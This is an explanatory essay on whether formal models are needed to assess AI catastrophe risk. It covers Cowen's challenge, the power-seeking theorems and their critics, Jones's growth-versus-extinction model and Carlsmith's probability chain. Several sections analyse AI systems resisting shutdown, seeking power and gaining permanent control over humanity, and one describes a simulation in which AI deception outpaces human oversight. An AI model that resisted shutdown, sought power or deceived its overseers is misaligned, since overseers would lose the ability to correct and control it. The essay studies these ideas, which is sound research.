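# Formal models as a standard of evidence in AI risk assessment

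## The demand for a formal model and what it asks for

AI risk assessment is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Company safety teams, academics and government institutes all do it. They disagree most about the worst harms, where the worry is that advanced AI could kill a very large number of people or even end humanity. Nobody has observed such an event, so much of the argument is about what evidence a claim of this kind needs before anyone should believe it or act on it. Some critics say it needs a formal model, which describes a process using explicit variables and rules, from which conclusions follow by proof or calculation. This requirement is an evidential standard, a rule about what kind or amount of evidence a claim needs before people may use it for a stated purpose.

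Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the demand in May 2023 on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. He said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI brings about the end of the world, and that nobody had produced one in some twenty years of serious discussion. With COVID or climate change, he said, anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them, and compare them with data. He did not want to dismiss any idea, but he wanted people who worry about AI to publish their assumptions so that others could argue about them. He complained that they wrote very long online essays instead.

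### The first replies

*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, set out the key passages and linked to a prediction market on whether Cowen would accept by October that such a model existed. One commenter responded by imagining someone ten million years ago trying to model the claim that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth would have won a fight, and there was no rising trend of sloth deaths to extrapolate. Reaching the right answer would have required a speculative story in which the chimpanzees' descendants invent weapons, and the commenter doubted that Cowen would count that as a model.

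This example works as a warning against inferring safety from the lack of a model, but it relies on hindsight. An observer at the time could have told equally vivid stories about many other species that never threatened anything, and the example offers no way to tell which story was true. That problem is a large part of Cowen's complaint.

Another commenter in the same discussion took the request seriously and narrowed it. Much of the worry about AI concerns self-improvement, where a system uses its abilities to increase its abilities, and the commenter compared two such loops. In the factory-building game Factorio, mining machines yield the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until the ore patches are full. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run more efficiently, can also be part of a loop where each round helps the next,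 yet nobody expects its improvement to run away. The difference is how much improvement each extra unit of resources produces. The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model of that curve, and added that a model needs more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982. This condition tests the model against data without requiring a catastrophe.

Somebody did build a small simulation in which the alignment of AI systems (roughly, how far they do what people intend) rises at first, then falls fast once the systems' skill at deception exceeds the human capacity to oversee them. Its author thought it far too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen, on seeing it, agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". That report is the only source for Cowen's view.

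On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the same post appeared, one commenter argued that so much was unknown about where the technology leads and what a very capable system would want that any mathematics at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge", a phrase that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Another pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an argument for catastrophe, and predicted that Cowen wouldn't like it. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) describes another candidate, an equation for AI doom that the blogger Rohit Krishnan had drafted the previous December. He based it on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable alien civilisations by multiplying factors. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had built detailed models of AI progress, though those end in a transformed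 economy rather than a disaster. Cowen's "not a single model" was therefore wrong if any explicit calculation counts, but close to right if the calculation has to describe how the disaster happens and then be tested against data.

### Whether Cowen has moved

Two months before the podcast, Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-writes. He argued that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He thought the correct response to predictions of extinction was "radical agnosticism", and considered every specific scenario pretty unlikely. If he is right, it is hard to see how any model could pass the test he set in May. He could reply that this is why the worriers should be less sure of themselves,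 but in the same essay he expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he had no model for that. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* makes a related complaint, that having no idea when something will happen is no reason to think it far off.

Cowen has kept asking for formal, checkable work since then, for instance when he said that the AI 2027 forecast should have been sent to a journal. His position appeared to change on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement called "We Must Act Now". Fortune (2026) printed its three points: AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years; this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster, with large-scale job displacement among the risks; and economists, policymakers and technology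 leaders must act now to understand the change and steer it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. Cowen signed the statement, according to Ryan Bourne, who hosted a discussion of it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, also names Cowen as a signatory and scolds him for signing, which he attributes to mood rather than argument.

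Cowen's signature is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems, because the statement is about jobs, living standards and institutions, not extinction, and he already regarded AI as a transformational technology in 2023. He did, however, sign a call for urgent action that contains no model.

A month later he again expressed doubt about catastrophe and proposed a different test. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told the worriers to spend five or ten thousand a year on put options, contracts that pay out when prices fall. He argued that most of the bad scenarios include a stage of visible disaster when the holder could cash in, well before everyone dies. Few worriers buy the puts, and he suspects that they don't really expect things to be that bad. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that people who fear AI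 believe first that it will become enormously capable, and only then that this carries some chance of extinction. The first belief matters more to an investor, and the tips Yglesias has had from such people were along the lines of "buy Nvidia". In any case, a portfolio is at best evidence of what its owner believes about prices, while a model was meant to help assess whether the belief is well founded.

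### Three things that go by the name of a model

Some of the crossed wires in 2023 came from the word "model", which covers at least three different products.

A mathematical theory starts from assumptions and proves what follows. According to New Savanna, Cowen responded in April 2023 to a paper on whether natural selection favours AIs over humans with a post whose title ended "Model this!" A very simple mathematical theory of this competition might take two populations growing at constant rates *a* and *b*. After time *t*, the ratio of the first to the second is its starting value multiplied by e^((a−b)t), so if *a* is larger than *b*, the first population eventually outnumbers the second by any given factor. Applying this result to AI systems and humans assumes that they resemble two such populations, and the algebra is not evidence for or against that assumption. The result also doesn't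 imply harm, since the second population keeps growing too if *b* is above zero.

A quantitative risk model outputs a probability or a distribution of harm. Risk in this sense combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives a common formula, R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. Suppose a flood has a one per cent chance of happening each year, the houses in its path are worth $10 million, and a flood would destroy 30 per cent of their value. The risk is then $30,000 a year. A single figure like this doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, because both come to one expected death. Most people would want to know which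 of the two they faced, which is a reason to ask for the whole distribution.

Benthall uses the formula to criticize claims about extinction. The exposure in these claims is clear enough, at most every human life from some date onward, but the hazard is just "AI", a term he thinks is too imprecise for the purpose. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but it is much weaker once somebody names a particular kind of system, a person or group using it, and the steps by which people come to harm.

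A forecasting simulation starts from a described state of the world and applies rules to move it forward in time. In a simple epidemic model, infected people pass the disease to some of the uninfected each day while others recover, and the output is a curve that anyone can compare with the actual case counts. The small model of deception and oversight is also a forecasting simulation, but its author had no such data to compare it with. Its rise and fall follow from the rules its author chose, and if oversight had grown faster, the fall might not have happened.

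Cowen's examples, COVID and climate, are fields where modellers run simulations and compare them with data. His other request, to see the assumptions, is less demanding, and either a theory or a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's satisfies it.

### What the model is for

What someone wants the model to do matters just as much. They may want it before they will consider a claim, as support for a stated probability, or as justification for a policy that is expensive or greatly restricts freedom. Cowen's challenge combined the first and last of these demands. On air, he invited the people worried about AI to "join the discourse of science", which concerns whether their claims get considered. According to the programme's description of the episode, which Cowen shared with his readers in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also objected on policy grounds, arguing that they are too willing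 to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

The 2026 statement claims that AI could displace workers on a large scale. Two hundred specialists think this is worth investigating, which is enough reason to consider it even without a formal model. If one of them put the chance at 30 per cent, nothing in the statement would support that number. The claim also falls well short of justifying a licensing regime, at least by the standard that the economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution applied on the Cato Institute podcast. He said that regulators should first show a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and think about how they might fail themselves. He saw no sign that the signatories had done so. Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* takes its title from a similar worry, that the need to act leads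 people to accept whatever action is on offer.

A model of harm alone would not meet Cochrane's test, because even if someone gave him a well-founded probability of mass unemployment, he would still ask whether the proposed rule made things better. Conversely, cheap measures can go ahead on very little evidence. Cowen, for example, was funding some alignment research through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, in the same months that he was telling people nobody could foresee AI's consequences. Who must produce the evidence when a measure is expensive is a separate dispute.

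### Why AI is awkward to model

Any model leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure everyone takes as given, such as how many people each infected person infects. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right variables and connections, such as whether an epidemic model needs a rule for people staying at home when the news gets bad. Modellers can explore parameter uncertainty by running the model many times with different numbers, but this does not address structural uncertainty. In the deception simulation, how fast deceptive skill grows is a parameter. The assumption that "deception" and "oversight" are single quantities that race each other is structural, so rerunning the simulation with different numbers would not test it.

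Past events, where they exist, help with both. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to learn from and new case counts every day. Climate scientists have well-tested physics and a long temperature record. There is no past AI catastrophe to fit a model to, so people borrow very different reference classes, meaning the sets of past events they use to estimate how often a kind of event occurs. Cochrane uses what he calls the last 500 technical innovations, in which displaced workers found other things to do and early dangers, like those of aeroplanes, were fixed. The sloth commenter uses what happened to other animals when a cleverer one appeared. Both classes contain real events, but those events don't show which class AI belongs to.

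The technology also keeps changing. The virus that causes COVID mutated but continued to spread from person to person, whereas a model fitted to the chatbots of early 2023 would now describe products that hardly anyone uses. The systems people worry about most do not exist yet. The $300 bounty was partly a way around this problem, since the commenter wanted the model to use measured trends in how machine-learning systems improve with more resources, which researchers can check as they go.

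How dangerous AI becomes also depends on what companies build, what governments permit, and how both react to warnings, including warnings from models. The difference from pandemics and climate change is one of degree, since people changed their behaviour during the pandemic and future warming depends on what they burn. Climate scientists handle this by running their models separately for several possible emissions paths. Human behaviour matters even more when economists try to estimate the economic damage from warming a century ahead, and Cochrane calls that research "extraordinarily low quality". He was arguing against more research on AI's economic effects, but his remark also applies to part of the field that Cowen had held up as the example to follow.

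## Mathematical theories of AI danger: what they prove and assume

Theorems about one part of the argument for AI catastrophe had been in circulation for more than three years when Cowen complained in 2023 that nobody had a mathematical model of it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined an older idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. People who fear AI often argue from this that a very capable system would resist shutdown and take power from humans. Sceptics answered that they were attributing human instincts to machines, and Turner and colleagues asked whether the conclusion follows without any such instincts.

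Later in 2023, the economist Charles Jones published a theory about how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Neither theory estimates how likely a catastrophe is.

### Why shutdown is seldom the best option

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a series of choices. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent's "goal" is its reward function, which gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

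In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or go to a junction that leads to three rooms. Shutdown and the three rooms are end states, which the agent can never leave. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the reward of its end state matters. The four end states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and one of the rooms is best with probability 3/4. If the junction led to 99 rooms, the probability that a room is best would be 99 per cent. The agent usually avoids shutdown because the junction leads to more end states, not because it fears death.

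The argument also works without random draws. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 1. They can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and the 10 falls on shutdown in six of these and on a room in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to define "most". They start with any reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and compare how many of the resulting functions favour each action. "Most" reward functions favour an action if, whichever function they start with, at least as many of the shuffled functions favour it as favour the alternative. That guarantees the action only half of the shuffled functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guarantee to three-quarters for a small environment much like this one.

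"Power" has a technical meaning here, the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of state *s* is

((1 − *d*)/*d*) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where V\*(*s*) is the value of the best policy starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, *d* is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

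The claim that optimal agents seek power in this sense is not true by definition, and in some environments it is false. Suppose one path keeps three end states within reach, while a more direct path leads to only two of them. The first path offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice only when the state that only it can reach has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the direct path reaches the best state sooner. Turner and colleagues use a case like this to show that their result needs conditions on the environment.

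### What the theorem requires

The main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger. Neither set may share states with any outcome outside the two sets that is optimal for some reward function. Under these conditions, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set. Here "tend" means that when a reward function is shuffled by reassigning its rewards among states, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

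Shutdown easily meets the conditions. The agent must be unable to leave the shutdown state, and there must be at least one other state where it could stay forever. If there are two or more such other states, the vote goes against shutdown for at least some reward functions and never goes in its favour. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. Death is a single state with no exit, while a living player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

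The conditions on the agent are harder to meet, because it must see the complete state of its world and follow an optimal policy. A companion result holds for any rate at which the agent discounts the future, but it requires symmetries that environments rarely have. The paper states that most real tasks hide part of the state, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power. The further claim that agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

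### Whether trained systems resemble the theorem's agents

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gap between the theorem and a catastrophe is much wider than that. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would be useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power in the technical sense is also useful to an agent whose goal is to save the whales. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorem supports a different premise, that a system already pursuing such a goal would resist shutdown.

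His second objection is to the counting of states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the small case above, with nine Dreamland states and three rooms, the best state would be in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4. By the same reasoning that suggested the agent would resist shutdown, it would now probably take itself out of action. A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then engineers have an easy fix. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly equivalent, but then the number of states is no longer much evidence about shutdown.

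A defender could add that the outside world contains more outcomes worth telling apart than Dreamland does. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which differences an AI system's goals respond to, and the theorem assumes a list of states from the start. The objection therefore shows an uncertainty about the model's structure that proofs within the model cannot remove.

Thorstad's last objection is that nobody picks an AI system's goals by shuffling. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually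 try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for the bad kind of power-seeking.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what goals training produces, which the theorem does not model. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give every living person tumours to speed up the research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act with real tools and a real objective, but it does count against the idea that a machine can only follow its instructions literally.

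Alexander Turner at first defended the focus on optimal agents. He argued that developers often use training algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone whose safety plan fails at that point should explain why it would work before then. He later called his failure to listen to the objection to this focus "a serious error". He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about the goals a system uses internally when it plans, but not about the reward function its developers train it on.

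His work with Tadepalli answers the complaint about optimality, but not the one about shuffled goals. It drops the requirement that agents be optimal and covers decision procedures that a change of parameters can redirect towards different outcomes. In the small case, an agent might settle at random for any end state whose reward exceeds some threshold. If it finds one, it still ends up in a room three times out of four, because the four states are interchangeable.

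In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an agent randomly selected desires and finds that rationality alone biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks there is important truth in instrumental convergence, but finds that it often predicts little, because in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. He expects it to predict more when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about most.

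### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that advanced AI would speed up growth and might kill everyone, and asks when a society should use it anyway. The answer depends heavily on the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is a person's yearly consumption. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. The curvature γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, well-being grows slowly but without limit as consumption rises. If γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū, even with infinite consumption.

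In the first version of the model, a society runs the AI for T years, during which consumption grows at rate g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. The society chooses T to maximise e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)). The best choice is to stop when the value of a year of life, divided by yearly consumption, reaches g/δ. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the society should run the AI until the ratio rises from 6 to 10.

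At γ = 1 the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, about 55, for the ratio to reach 10. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, with today's consumption set to 1, the ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher. The society should then stop after four and a half years, having run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, g/δ is 5, which is below the ratio's starting value of 6, so the society should never start, even at γ = 1.

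Jones writes that these yearly risks are "completely made up". His second version does not require one. Society instead takes a single gamble when it adopts AI, and the model gives the highest probability of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, either growth rises to 10 per cent a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may also halve.

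| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk of extinction than 10 per cent growth does, because people are already close to the ceiling on well-being. Lower mortality justifies far more risk. Extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so the curvature of the utility function doesn't reduce their value. Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year after allowing for births. Adding 1 per cent mortality makes a constant stream of well-being worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75 per cent chance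 of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so by this rough calculation longer lives alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction.

When Jones lowers the discount rate, giving more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 with infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if mortality is unchanged. If mortality is halved, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent. People who care more about the distant future might be expected to accept less risk, so many readers will take this rise as a reason to doubt the welfare calculation. Jones points out that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, which many people would reject. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

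The percentages in the table are thresholds, not estimates of how likely AI is to kill everyone, and readers have to compare them with a probability from elsewhere. The extinction risk is an input to the first version too, so neither version can be evidence for it. Stanford GSB Insights (2024) reports Jones's caution that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. His follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), again takes the danger from expert opinion. It calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head.

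The model is still useful for locating disagreements. Suppose two people put the risk at 10 per cent and accept γ = 2, but only one expects AI to halve mortality. That person should go ahead and the other should refuse, and further argument about the probability of extinction would not resolve their disagreement. Explicit models also make mistakes easier to find. Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses in AI development, and disclosed in August 2025 that his code had been finding local optima instead of global ones. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal for some parameter values where the original results were wrong.

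### Generality, realism and precision

The biologist Richard Levins thought that simplifications as drastic as these were unavoidable. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wrote that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some taking a lifetime each. Even if somebody solved the equations, the answer would mean nothing to the people reading it. Modellers want generality, realism and precision, but they can't maximise all three at once. Fishery biologists often give up generality to make testable predictions about particular populations. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only that one quantity would be larger than another. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) added that a poor model can improve on all three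 at once, and that the conflict arises as models approach the limit of what is possible.

By this account, the power-seeking theorem lacks realism. It covers every reward function in a huge class of environments and gives exact results, but no trained system meets its conditions. Jones's model makes a similar tradeoff, and the precision of the figures in his table comes from the equations, not from measurements of AI.

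Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Early geneticists assumed a constant environment, which Levins considered reasonable for asking whether weak natural selection could produce evolutionary change. Assuming randomly assigned goals is similarly reasonable for asking whether an agent needs human-like instincts to avoid shutdown. The theorem shows that it doesn't, which answers one of the sceptics' objections. But the assumption is a poor one for estimating how likely a particular company's system is to resist shutdown, because the company has worked hard to give the system specific goals.

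Levins also proposed testing conclusions drawn from unrealistic models by studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Three quite different models led him to conclude that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broader range of conditions. By contrast, a standard growth equation implies that faster-breeding species have smaller average populations, but adding a single term for outside predation can reverse that result.

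The tendency to keep options open does fairly well on this test, since it appears both in Turner's decision processes and in Gallow's decision theory. But both models assign goals without regard to training, so they are not independent on the most disputed assumption. Jones's finding that societies with γ of 2 or more should be cautious still holds when he replaces fast growth with infinite consumption. It largely disappears when he adds lower mortality, much as Levins's population result did when predation was added.

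### Ideas that waited for a model

If models are this limited, it matters what happens to ideas that don't have one. The economist Paul Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes such an idea from his own field. In the 1940s and 1950s, development economists argued that poor countries could get stuck in poverty because modern industry is profitable only if other industries modernise too. This argument depended on economies of scale, which economists did not yet know how to fit into a model of a whole economy. As the profession came to insist on formal models, it dropped the idea. By the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, it seemed meaningless rather than wrong.

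He compares this to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century mapmakers relied on travellers' reports to fill in the interior, and drew rivers and cities as well as people with mouths in their stomachs. As standards improved, mapmakers stopped accepting second-hand reports, so they removed the real rivers as well as the imaginary people. The interior stayed blank until explorers with proper instruments reached it.

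Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a simple model of the development trap in 1989. In a version with illustrative numbers, ten workers make ten units of a good by traditional methods. A modern factory needs four workers before it can make anything, plus 0.4 of a worker per unit, so ten workers make 15 units. The price is always 1, because traditional producers would undercut any higher price, but modern workers demand 1.4 times the traditional wage. A factory that modernises alone still sells only ten units. It needs eight workers, pays them 11.2, and loses money. If every industry modernises, incomes rise and each factory sells 15 units, pays its ten workers 14, and makes a profit. The country can therefore stay poor even though everyone in business is rational and well informed. At a wage of 1.2, a lone factory would make money and there would be no trap, while at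 1.6 even joint modernisation would fail.

Before the model, the trap sounded as if it must be true. Krugman thought a major benefit of the model was showing that the trap might be true, depending on numbers people could measure. His story partly supports Cowen, because he thinks economists were basically right to insist on models and that ideas without them fade. But the idea went without a model for decades because economists lacked the tools to build one, so the absence was never good evidence that the idea was false. Like the sloth example, though, his story relies on hindsight, since he picked an idea that turned out to make sense.

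The power-seeking theorems showed that AI can resist shutdown without any human-like drive. Their critics then identified assumptions that the verbal argument for this fear had left vague. It would now help most to measure which goals training produces and how those goals change when developers alter the training.

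## Multiplying probabilities along an argument for catastrophe

Jones's thresholds help only someone who already has a probability of catastrophe to compare with them. One way to produce such a probability is to split an informal argument for catastrophe into premises, assign each a probability and multiply. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second if the first has happened. If there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40 per cent chance that rain would stop the cricket, there is a 20 per cent chance that rain stops the cricket. That figure leaves out every other reason the match might stop. The rule works for any number of steps, provided each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having come true.

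### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this rule to the fear that AI systems will take power from humans. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He defined an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His probabilities are for events by 2070.

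| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
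| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40 per cent figures lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power under any conditions, but he was much less sure it would be hard to build one that doesn't seek power under the conditions it actually meets. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity permanently losing control.

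He would have added a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but gave no new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress can't easily explain the rise by itself, because even if the first premise were certain, the product would be only 7.9 per cent, and the extra point or two would leave the total just short of 10. He had probably also become more worried about at least one of the later premises.

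Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The 5 per cent is therefore one person's judgement, divided into six premises. The division is useful because a critic can say which premise is wrong and see how much changing it alters the result. Raising the third premise to 80 per cent, for example, doubles the result.

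### The MTAIR diagram

A single chain of claims can't show all the branches in arguments about AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report of a project to map those branches, describes a causal diagram in which arrows connect each hypothesis to others that depend on it. The project started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements, then added material from the literature and from talks with experts. The resulting diagram covers possible routes to very capable AI, how quickly its abilities might grow, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control.

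The project delivered this map and an initial version of software that accepts probabilities. It had also planned to collect numbers from experts for the map, but the quantified model it presented in 2023 was much narrower. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* turns Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive calculator and includes estimates from researchers who had reviewed his report. The reviewers' median probability of catastrophe was 9.15 per cent, but their estimates varied enormously. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of doom have failed.

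Participants in a workshop on the model found more problems with how it divides the argument into premises. A system that took over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never cause a recognisable $1 trillion disaster. The third premise also doesn't specify whether there are well-behaved AI systems that could help stop the bad ones, so two people estimating the fourth premise may be imagining very different worlds. Moving a slider, which addresses uncertainty about parameters, does not resolve these doubts about the model's structure.

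Drawing such diagrams has since become faster. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to convert written arguments into Bayesian networks, diagrams that give the probability of each hypothesis under every combination of the hypotheses it depends on. The software extracted Carlsmith's argument in minutes instead of weeks, but Meyer describes the validation as preliminary, and even a perfect extraction would be no better supported than the original argument.

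### When doubts about the premises go together

The probability of catastrophe depends partly on whether the uncertainties about the premises are correlated, which is easy to miss because the list of premises doesn't show it. Suppose an argument has six premises, and each is equally likely to deserve a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent, so the average for each is 50 per cent. If the uncertainties are independent, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.6 per cent. If the premises either all deserve 10 per cent or all deserve 90 per cent, it is about 27 per cent.

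If the premises vary independently, there are 64 equally likely combinations. The mean of their products is 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6 per cent. The median is much lower, at about 0.07 per cent, which is the product when three premises have a probability of 90 per cent and three have 10 per cent. The risk is below 1 per cent in 57 of the 64 combinations. More than half of the mean comes from the single combination in which every premise has a probability of 90 per cent and the risk is 53 per cent.

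Now suppose the probabilities of the six premises are correlated, perhaps because they all depend on how hard it is to control AI. In one case every premise has a probability of 90 per cent, and the risk is 53 per cent. In the other, every premise has a probability of 10 per cent, and the risk is one in a million. If the two cases are equally likely, the mean risk is about 27 per cent, seventeen times as high as before, although the average probability of each premise is still 50 per cent.

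### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, is about the gap between the mean and the median. Froolow entered it in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted its views on AI challenged. Froolow searched online forums for models with explicit steps and probabilities, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it.

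Froolow then asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a similar chain, this time assuming that someone invents human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes control. But Froolow thought averaging first concealed the uncertainty, so instead picked one person's answer at random for each of the six questions, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3 per cent, and the headline figure was 1.6 per cent.

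The products are often small because a low answer can lower the product more than a high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60 per cent multiply to 4.7 per cent. Changing one of them to 10 per cent cuts the product to 0.8 per cent, while changing it to 100 per cent raises the product only to 7.8 per cent. Froolow concluded that "means are misleading" and that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

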